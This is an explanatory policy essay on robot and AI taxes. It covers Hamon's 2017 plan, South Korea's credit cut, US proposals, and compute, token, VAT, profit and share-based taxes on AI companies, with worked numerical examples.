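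Institut Montaigne's *Programme de Benoit Hamon* (2017), a costing by a French think tank, left the robot tax out of its totals. Hamon had not specified how to calculate the tax, and the exemption would have excluded many of the firms he wanted to tax. The institute estimated that the first stage of the universal income would cost about 39 billion euros a year. Hamon planned to redirect 10 billion from an existing tax credit for employers, leaving about 29 billion to come from the robot tax and other sources. If the robot tax raised 20,000 euros a year for each replaced worker, it would have to apply to 1.45 million replaced workers, about 5% of the French workforce, to raise the 29 billion alone.

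The exemption made economic sense because it spared some machines that helped a firm grow and hire. But if French robot users hired while their rivals shrank, as Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found in Spain, Hamon's tax would have exempted many of those users. The firms losing jobs would have owed nothing either, because they had no robots.

It would also have created an abrupt threshold. A factory with 200 workers that installed ten robots would have owed nothing if it had hired one person, but tax on all ten robots if one person had left.

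Hamon won about 6% of the vote in the first round, and the proposal ended with his candidacy. After Hamon's defeat, Burleigh (2017) attacked it in *The Robot Tax* as a tax on innovation and jobs, and said Hamon had proposed it because his basic income plan was expensive.

### South Korea's smaller tax credit

In August 2017 the South Korean government announced a cut to the tax credit for companies that invested in equipment to raise productivity. Yoon reported this as a first step towards a robot tax, but quoted an industry source who explained that it was not a direct tax on robots. Robohub, however, repeated the description of the measure as the world's first tax on robots.

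The reduced credit still lowered taxes for companies that bought robots. It fell from 3% of the cost to 1% for large companies and from 5% to 3% for mid-sized ones, while small companies kept 7%, according to The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025). The credit covered a range of productivity-enhancing equipment, whether or not it replaced workers.

The credit had also been due to expire at the end of 2017. The government proposed to extend it to the end of 2019 at the lower rates, so the proposal prolonged a subsidy for automation that would otherwise have ended. The National Assembly passed its package of tax changes in December, most of them due to take effect from 2018, according to KPMG's *Korean Tax Update* (2017).

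The measure was not a robot tax, but it raised the cost of a robot for the affected companies by about 2%, close to the rates in several of the optimal-tax models. It therefore offers rare evidence of how firms might respond to a modest tax. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) compared robot installations by industry and investment by individual firms before and after the reform. It found that automation investment fell sharply in industries with many affected companies.

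Robot installations fell by 28% relative to the same industries in Japan, according to ITIF's summary of the study. The drop is surprisingly large for a 2% price rise, perhaps because many of the purchases were barely worthwhile even with the full credit.

The credit may not explain the whole difference, because other tax changes affected many of the same companies but not Japanese industries. The December package that KPMG describes limited the past losses that large companies could deduct and set a 25% tax rate on profits above 300 billion won.

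Holtmann and colleagues found that companies' responses depended on their finances. Those short of money cut total investment, while others bought fewer robots, hired more workers and put money into more productive uses. The economists concluded that the credit had encouraged wasteful investment in automation.

The effect on jobs is less certain. Holtmann and colleagues report that affected companies increased employment, and Braun (2026) repeats this finding in her dissertation, *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*. ITIF, which opposes robot taxes, reports that the average effect was not statistically significant and that only companies without money problems shifted towards hiring. ITIF also says the cut for large companies was from 7% to 3%, which conflicts with The Korea Times and with the 2-point cut Braun describes.

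If the study is right, South Korea gained something by reducing a tax break for machines, as Brollo and colleagues' advice suggests it would. A country without such a tax break would not necessarily gain by taxing robots. Removing a subsidy can stop investments that were worthwhile only because of it, but a tax can also stop investments that would be profitable without a subsidy.

### American proposals from 2018 to 2025

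The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider made the fullest case for changing the US tax system in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (2018). They argued that firms avoid taxes on wages when they replace workers with machines, so tax rules can make automation profitable even when it is not otherwise efficient. They wanted the tax system to be at least neutral between people and machines, and to keep automation from reducing tax revenue.

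Abbott and Bogenschneider proposed several possible tax changes. A government could refuse to let firms deduct the cost of machines that replace workers. It could charge firms for automating the way unemployment insurance charges them for layoffs, or make companies pay a version of the tax that self-employed people pay on their earnings. It could also give tax breaks for employing people, or raise the corporate tax rate.

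Refusing firms a tax deduction for machines could remove the saving from replacing a worker. Suppose a firm pays 25% tax on its profits and can deduct a worker's full cost of 60,000 a year, so she costs it 45,000 after tax. Without a deduction, a machine that costs 45,000 a year would also cost the firm 45,000 after tax, and the firm would gain nothing by replacing her. Refusing the deduction would have the same effect as a deductible charge of 15,000 a year on the machine, and the tax authority would have to decide which machines the rule applied to.

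A tax break for employing people would not need such a list, and it resembles the payroll tax cut that Acemoglu and colleagues favoured. A higher corporate tax rate would not need one either, but would do little to protect jobs. Abbott and Bogenschneider's diagnosis therefore supports reforming existing taxes at least as well as it supports a robot tax.

In September 2019, Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York and a candidate for president, proposed a robot tax in *Wired*. Large companies that eliminated jobs through automation without providing adequate replacements would have paid five years of payroll taxes at once for each job eliminated. For a job that paid $50,000 a year, the charge would have been $38,250, counting both the employer's and the employee's shares of the 15.3% tax. He also proposed a new federal agency to oversee automation. De Blasio left the race later that month.

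His charge depended on the lost job, so nobody would have had to value a robot. But an official would still have had to decide whether automation had caused the loss and whether the replacement job was good enough. Start-ups that had never employed anyone would have paid nothing.

In October 2025 the Democratic staff of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, a report for Senator Bernie Sanders. The staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. To help the workers affected, they recommended a robot tax on large corporations, which Congress did not enact. They also recommended a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay and a share of company profits for employees.

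The estimate is weak evidence for the tax because the staff asked ChatGPT to judge how far AI could take over the tasks in different occupations, which does not show how many employers will replace their workers or how many new jobs will appear. If the estimate proved right, more than half of the US labour force would be affected, and Brollo and colleagues' exception for severe disruption might apply. But the government would need far more money than it could raise from a tax that firms could escape by reorganising.

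### How the proposals fare against the five premises

The table lists the premises of the IMF economists' argument that count most against each proposal, and those that count least.

| Proposal | Strongest objections | Objections it avoids or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | Identifying replacement; lost output; better sources of revenue | Direct help, because the tax would pay for it |
| Delvaux report | Identifying replacement, under the 2016 reporting duty | Lost output, because it set no tax |
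| Hamon | Identifying replacement; better sources of revenue | Lost output at firms that grow |
| South Korea | Lost output, where the equipment helped workers | Identifying replacement; removing tax bias |
| Abbott and Bogenschneider | Identifying replacement, for options that single out machines | Removing tax bias, for options that change existing taxes |
| De Blasio | Identifying replacement; lost output | Direct help, if firms provide good replacement jobs |
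| Sanders | Identifying replacement; lost output; better sources of revenue | Direct help, because the tax would pay for it |

South Korea largely avoided the problem of identification because it used an existing list of equipment and did not try to find out what happened to workers. The cut therefore also applied to equipment that helped workers. The other proposals targeted the replacement of workers more directly but would have been harder to administer.

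The IMF's premise that helping workers directly is better than slowing automation is weakest against advocates who wanted a robot tax to fund retraining or income support, because they could accept it and still want the tax. The premise that other taxes raise money better matters more against them. Hamon, for example, relied on a tax of unknown yield to fund a permanent and expensive benefit. The revenue premise is weakest for AI rented from very profitable foreign vendors, which the 2017 debate about factory robots hardly considered.

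Most of the IMF economists' reasons were already familiar in 2017. Summers asked why robots should be taxed when other labour-saving technology was not, and Shiller acknowledged that robots were difficult to define. Seamans and the robotics industry warned of lost investment, and Kallas warned that businesses could move abroad. Boni preferred helping workers to introducing a new tax, and Summers preferred to redistribute a larger output.

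The argument about bias in the tax code developed more slowly. Gates hinted at it in 2017 when he compared a taxed worker with an untaxed robot, but he concluded that governments should tax the robot. Abbott and Bogenschneider described the problem in 2018, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated its size in 2020, and Brollo and colleagues recommended reconsidering the tax breaks in 2024. The IMF economists were also more specific than Summers about which other taxes to use, naming taxes on economic rents and individuals' capital income.

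The temporary tax in Brollo and colleagues' simulation also gives some support to Shiller's idea of a moderate tax during the transition. Advice against "blunt" robot taxes counts less against his idea than against the others put forward in 2017.

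## Taxes on computing power, AI services and AI companies

In 2017, people thought of a robot tax as a tax on factory robots, but by 2026 most new proposals were for taxes on AI itself. Bill Gates, for example, suggested taxing tokens, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and writes.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, October 2026) lists charges that American cities, states or the federal government could adopt. Only four of the 34, including the robot tax, are automation taxes that employers would pay. Most of the others fall on data centres, chips, data, or AI companies and their products. Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur surveyed the options for Brookings in the same month.

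These taxes mostly avoid the problem of identifying machines that replace workers. A government can count chips or add up an AI company's sales without knowing whether customers used AI to replace workers. But the taxes also fall on AI that helps workers, so they may be even less well targeted than a robot tax.

In a poll cited by Ramzanali, 64% of voters in US battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* predicts that several new federal tax questions will come up that year.

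| Tax | Who owes it | Where the state collects it | What escapes it | Does it raise the cost of using AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Data-centre operators or chip buyers | Where the chips are | AI that runs in foreign data centres | Yes, for helpful and displacing uses alike |
| Token tax | AI providers | Where the customer is, if charged at the point of sale | Models that a firm runs on its own machines | Yes, for both alike unless the law singles out job cuts |
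| Subscription tax | AI providers | Where the subscriber is | Free services, and AI bundled with other software | Yes, for both alike |
| Higher tax on profits | AI companies | Where they report their profits | Companies with no taxable profit, and profits moved abroad | Not directly |
| Tax paid in shares | AI companies, at their shareholders' expense | Where the company is based | Foreign AI companies | Not directly |

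### Computing power

Data centres are large, use a lot of electricity and cannot be moved once built, so a compute tax is fairly easy to collect domestically. A government could tax chips when they are bought or imported, or tax the electricity they use. Ideas among American progressives range from token taxes to an excise tax on data centres' energy, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

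Suppose a worker costs a firm 60,000 a year, and an AI service that could replace her costs 30,000, of which 12,000 pays for computing. A 10% compute tax would add 1,200 to the price if the provider passed it on, and the firm would still replace her. To keep her in her job, the tax would have to add more than 30,000, which would require a rate above 250%. A hospital that uses the same kind of chips to check scans nobody had time to check would pay the same rate.

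Providers would move their computing abroad long before the rate got that high, since a French customer may not notice whether a model runs in France or Norway. A country that buys most of its AI from abroad also has little computing to tax, so a compute tax would raise the least money in the countries where Barhoumi and colleagues expect revenue losses to be worst.

The revenue could also shrink at home. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that taxing the computing used to train models discourages the work that improves them, and leaves less to tax as training becomes more efficient. If a company learned to train the same model with half the computing, its tax would halve, even if it sold the model for as much as before.

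Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, makes a broader objection in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. He argues that a compute tax is a tax on capital and discourages the investment that makes AI cheaper and more widely available. He compares it to taxing ladders to protect people who climb trees for coconuts with their bare hands. He would rather make ladders cheap and, if the government wants to redistribute, tax the coconuts. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) also rejects the tax and traces the idea to Gates's 2017 proposal.

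The comparison of AI to a ladder for picking coconuts fits workers who will use AI themselves. A translator whose customers now use AI directly does not benefit from cheaper AI in her work, so she depends on the government to tax the gains from AI and give her a share.

Albrecht was responding partly to economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in a dispute summarised by TaxProf Blog. Economists usually oppose taxes on machines and software because workers depend on them to raise their productivity and pay. Trammell and Patel argued that advanced robotics and AI would undermine this reasoning. Albrecht replied that the reasoning holds as long as robots have not taken over completely.

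The disagreement is therefore partly about when a tax on capital might become sensible. Korinek and Lockwood, who take a middle position, want governments to distinguish AI services sold to final consumers from AI that firms use as productive capital. They think it may become desirable in the longer term to tax the resources that artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) accumulates for itself.

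A better argument for a compute tax today is that governments subsidise computing. Ramzanali points to states that exempt data centres from sales tax or reduce their property tax, and to the federal immediate deduction. A compute tax could offset these subsidies, but a government could also remove them. Tax Foundation describes Senator Bernie Moreno's RECLAIM Act, a bill that would impose a 100% federal tax on state and local incentives for large AI data centres. If a state waived $5 million in sales tax on servers, the federal tax would be $5 million, cancelling the benefit of the waiver.

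Moreno's bill resembles Brollo and colleagues' advice to reconsider tax breaks for software and hardware. If ordinary firms pay the sales tax on their equipment, the bill would not penalise computing compared with other investment. A new compute tax on top of normal taxes would penalise computing, and the objection to blunt robot taxes applies fully to such a tax.

### Tokens

Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax, which they define as a surcharge on the use of a model, collected at the point of sale. A French firm would owe the same tax whether the model ran in Paris or Texas. They see this as an advantage over earlier robot tax proposals, because the country where people use the AI gets the revenue.

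They also argue that governments could enforce the tax through existing compute governance, the methods for tracking the hardware that runs AI. That could work for large data centres, but a tax at the point of sale would miss a firm that downloads a freely available model and runs it on its own computers, because the firm buys no tokens. A high rate would encourage more firms to do this, especially large ones with enough work to keep the computers busy.

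If the tax were collected only from domestic providers, customers could also avoid it by switching to foreign services. *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026), from the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, raises this objection and notes that a fixed charge per token would take a larger share of the price as prices fell. A charge of 1 euro per million tokens is a 10% tax if the provider sells them for 10 euros, but a 100% tax if the price falls to 1 euro.

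Charging a percentage of the price would solve this problem and remove the need to count tokens. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that governments can define a single token, because digital things can be divided and rearranged in countless ways. Models also split text differently, so under a fixed charge per token, two providers could owe different amounts for the same translation. But a tax set as a percentage of the price is really a sales tax on AI services.

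Counting tokens is also a poor way to measure displacement. Suppose one firm's AI uses 5,000 tokens to handle a call that used to take an employee ten minutes, while another firm's AI coding assistant uses 500,000 tokens to test code that nobody would have tested by hand. The second firm would owe a hundred times as much tax, although its AI replaced no one.

Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has tried to target the tax more narrowly. His AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts", as his co-sponsor Sara Jacobs puts it in Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. The revenue would help create jobs for workers left behind by AI. TaxProf Blog, relaying a New York Times interview with Casar, describes the plan as a token tax.

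A higher charge for uses that lead to job cuts would be better targeted than a flat charge on every token. But officials would again have to decide which job cuts AI had caused, and AI providers could not tell them because they know only how many tokens each customer bought.

A token tax can also be charged more than once when one business sells to another. Suppose a software company buys tokens for 100, pays a 10% tax and uses them to run an AI bookkeeping service. It sells the service to a shop for 210, a price that includes the 10 of tax. If the service is also taxable, the shop pays another 21 in tax, partly on tokens that were already taxed. A large company that did everything itself would owe the tax only once or not at all.

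This problem does not arise when a household buys AI for its own use. A tax on that purchase falls on consumption and does not change how firms produce, which is why Korinek and Lockwood distinguish final services from capital. Tax Foundation's *AI Tax Policy*, in its account of a symposium organised by Anthropic, describes the two economists as advocating taxes on token generation, robots and robot services. Given their distinction and their opposition to a robot tax in today's economy, this account is better evidence of the range of taxes they consider than of support for taxing every business that uses AI now.

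### Subscriptions and value-added tax

A special tax on AI subscriptions would be simpler than a token tax, since the provider already sends a bill. It would miss free services that make money from advertising. It would also require tax authorities to separate AI from the products that companies sell with it. If an office software package includes an AI assistant, the seller can attribute almost all of the price to the word processor.

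Most countries outside the United States already tax AI subscriptions through value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption that businesses collect in stages. At a rate of 20%, a subscription priced at 20 a month before tax costs 24. In the EU, a foreign provider that sells to consumers generally has to charge the VAT of the customer's country, even if it has no office there. A country can therefore tax a company's sales through VAT even when it cannot tax the company's profits.

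A business that buys the same service usually gets the VAT back. Suppose a furniture company sells chairs for 200,000 a year, charges its customers 40,000 in VAT and employs the worker who costs 60,000. Her wage carries no VAT to reclaim, so if the company has no purchases, it passes the full 40,000 to the state.

Now suppose the company replaces her with an AI service that costs 30,000 plus 6,000 in VAT. The company deducts the 6,000 from the 40,000 it collected and pays the state 34,000, while the AI provider pays the other 6,000. The state still receives 40,000, and the service costs the company 30,000 after the deduction. If the provider is in another country, the company typically records the VAT itself and deducts it on the same return.

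Governments refund VAT so that it falls on what people finally buy, however firms produce it. The refund stops VAT from building up in the same way as the token tax on the bookkeeping service, and keeps it from affecting the company's choice between a worker and a machine.

In many countries, banks, insurers and hospitals cannot reclaim the VAT they pay, because they charge no VAT on most of their services. An insurer that bought an AI service for 50,000 would pay 60,000 with VAT, the same as the worker costs. VAT then protects her job a little, but this is a side effect, since it also makes an outside law firm or cleaning company more expensive.

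If businesses could not reclaim a special tax on AI subscriptions, it would raise the cost of AI that helps staff as much as the cost of AI that replaces them. If they could reclaim it, the tax would fall mainly on households, and employers who replace workers would get their money back.

Some economists see no need for a separate tax. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, quoted by Bloomberg Government, doubts that AI will displace workers faster than society can handle and argues that governments can tax the new income and consumption in the same way as the old. This is a good answer if the aim is to raise money from AI, but the United States has no national VAT, so it would have to create one or rely on state sales taxes. Ramzanali's 34 options include both a VAT and a sales tax on digital goods.

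### Profits and revenue

A higher tax on AI companies' profits does not have to distinguish between users. A profit tax does not change which price is most profitable for an AI company, just as it does not change how much automation is most profitable for a firm, so the company has no direct reason to charge its customers more. The objection to blunt robot taxes therefore hardly applies, especially if the company can deduct its investment immediately.

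AI companies' profits are difficult to tax. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The statutory rate is 21%, but he cites effective rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon.

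Immediate deductions for data centres probably explain part of the gap. They mostly postpone tax, so these rates may rise when the companies build less. Until then, raising the 21% rate would bring in much less than it might appear.

Congress could tax revenue instead. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund that the industry would pay for, and Tax Foundation reports that his plan mentions taxes on profits or revenues but doesn't specify which. A company with sales of 100 and costs of 120 would owe nothing under a profit tax but 3 under a 3% revenue tax. A competitor with the same sales and costs of 95 would also owe 3 under the revenue tax, which is 60% of its profit. Both would try to pass the charge on to customers, so a revenue tax would work much like a token tax.

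The physical-presence rule for taxing foreign companies' profits is a further obstacle for other countries. *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (Saadoun, 2026) gives the example of Facebook, which has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there. Saadoun, of Human Rights Watch, cites an analysis which found that six large technology companies earned nearly half of their $11 trillion in revenue outside the United States between 2015 and 2024, but only 30% of the taxes they reported went to foreign governments.

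Dozens of governments are negotiating a United Nations tax treaty that could change this rule, and they could adopt it in 2027. African countries have proposed letting states also tax a company where its customers pay and where it engages with the market. But the United States has walked out of the negotiations. Saadoun also warns that countries that tax technology companies on their own typically raise modest amounts and risk American retaliation. A treaty may not remove that risk if the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, does not join.

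### The AI companies' own proposals

Anthropic and OpenAI have both suggested higher taxes on companies that benefit from AI. OpenAI did so in its paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Saadoun describes these proposals as part of the companies' case for adopting AI widely.

Both companies have a large interest in the outcome because they sell AI that can displace workers and would owe many of the taxes under discussion. They also need the public to accept their products. A promise to share the gains could make voters less likely to demand strict limits on AI, and those limits might cost the companies far more than a tax.

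AI companies have a financial interest in which taxes governments choose, and they can support some at little immediate cost. A company without taxable profit can back a higher tax on profits without paying more right away, while Alphabet and Microsoft would pay more immediately. Anthropic's staged plan, which delays new tax bases until unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, would also cost the company little for now.

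Some proposals are harder to explain by self-interest. According to Bloomberg Government, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a token tax, which the company would owe on its sales even when it was losing money. If its competitors owed the same tax, Anthropic could pass much of the cost on to customers, but it would probably still sell less.

### Shares in AI companies

A government can also tax an unprofitable company by taking shares instead of money. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, the law professors Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. They set out an earlier version of the plan in an academic paper, *Sharing the Algorithm*.

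Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth 10 each. It issues another 100 million shares to a public trust, so that the public owns half of the company. The company is still worth 1 billion, but each share is now worth 5, so the original shareholders have lost 500 million. The company has paid no cash and can go on investing.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a stake of this size in June 2026. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would use a one-time tax to give the public half of the shares in the leading AI companies. Thomson Reuters says the proceeds would go directly to Americans or wherever Congress decided. It describes Casar's tax as narrower than Sanders's, with more specific spending plans.

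LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* values Sanders's stake at $7 trillion and defends the legality of collecting tax in shares. In 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed oyster beds in the Chesapeake Bay. The case shows that a tax need not be paid in money. A court might still treat shares differently, because a company has to create them and they usually carry votes.

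The $7 trillion stake is worth roughly $20,000 for each American, but that is the value of the shares, not a yearly income. A 2% dividend would give each person about $400 a year. Selling the whole stake would fund universal payments of $15,000 a year for less than a year and a half, and selling that many shares would lower their price. The stake would be worth much more if AI companies took over a large part of the economy, which is also when displaced workers would most need the money.

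Taking shares in AI companies does not make AI more expensive to use, so it avoids the main objection to a blunt robot tax, but it doesn't protect anyone's job. The danger is that investors will expect the government to take shares again. An investor who puts 100 into an AI company may need 105 back after a year. If she expects the government to take half of the shares again, the investment has to grow to 210 to leave her with 105. A one-time tax is therefore much less harmful than a repeated one, but only if investors believe it will not happen again.

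The tax also faces practical objections. A half stake in Alphabet would include half of its search and advertising business, which existed long before the current AI boom. A government that relied on dividends from AI companies might become reluctant to regulate them. The tax would be of little use to countries without large AI companies, because they have no authority to make an American company issue shares to them.

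In Thomson Reuters' *Republicans Hesitant on AI Taxes, Says Expert*, the expert asks whether Sanders is responding to AI or has found a new argument for something he always wanted. Sanders did support wealth taxes before the AI boom, but that is not an argument against the plan itself. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) lists a public stake as one of three broad ways Congress could use taxes to respond to AI. The other two are sharing the gains more fairly and charging for specific harms. ITEP does not recommend any particular tax.

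### The panel in Bangkok

The annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in October 2026 included a session called "Rethinking Taxation for the AI Era". bangkokbiznews reports that the session covered whether to introduce special taxes on computing, energy or AI subscriptions, where governments should tax the profits of large technology companies, and whether to tax labour or capital more.

Adrian Brown, founder and chief executive of the Windfall Trust, urged governments to start testing now how well they could cope with the pressure AI could put on public budgets. In his organisation's model, revenue falls by 3% to 4% if AI displaces about 30% of workers over ten years, and by about 8% if profits also move abroad. Extra welfare spending would bring the total pressure on budgets into double digits.

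The argument for special taxes was that slowing the replacement of workers could reduce the damage to employment, though opponents argued that it would also delay higher wages and productivity. Another option was to change the balance between existing taxes on capital and labour, which is closer to what the IMF economists recommended in April.

Views expressed on a panel at an IMF meeting are not IMF advice. Brown does not work for the IMF, although his organisation helped design the workshop behind the April note.

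Brown also pointed out that AI could make some services very cheap or free, leaving fewer paid transactions to tax. If a customer used to pay a translator 200 plus 40 in VAT and now uses a free AI service, the state loses the 40, unless the customer spends the 240 on something else that bears VAT at the same rate. A sales tax on AI would collect nothing from the free translation. A fixed charge per token would raise revenue from it, since the provider would owe the charge even if the customer paid nothing, but the provider might then stop offering the service for free.
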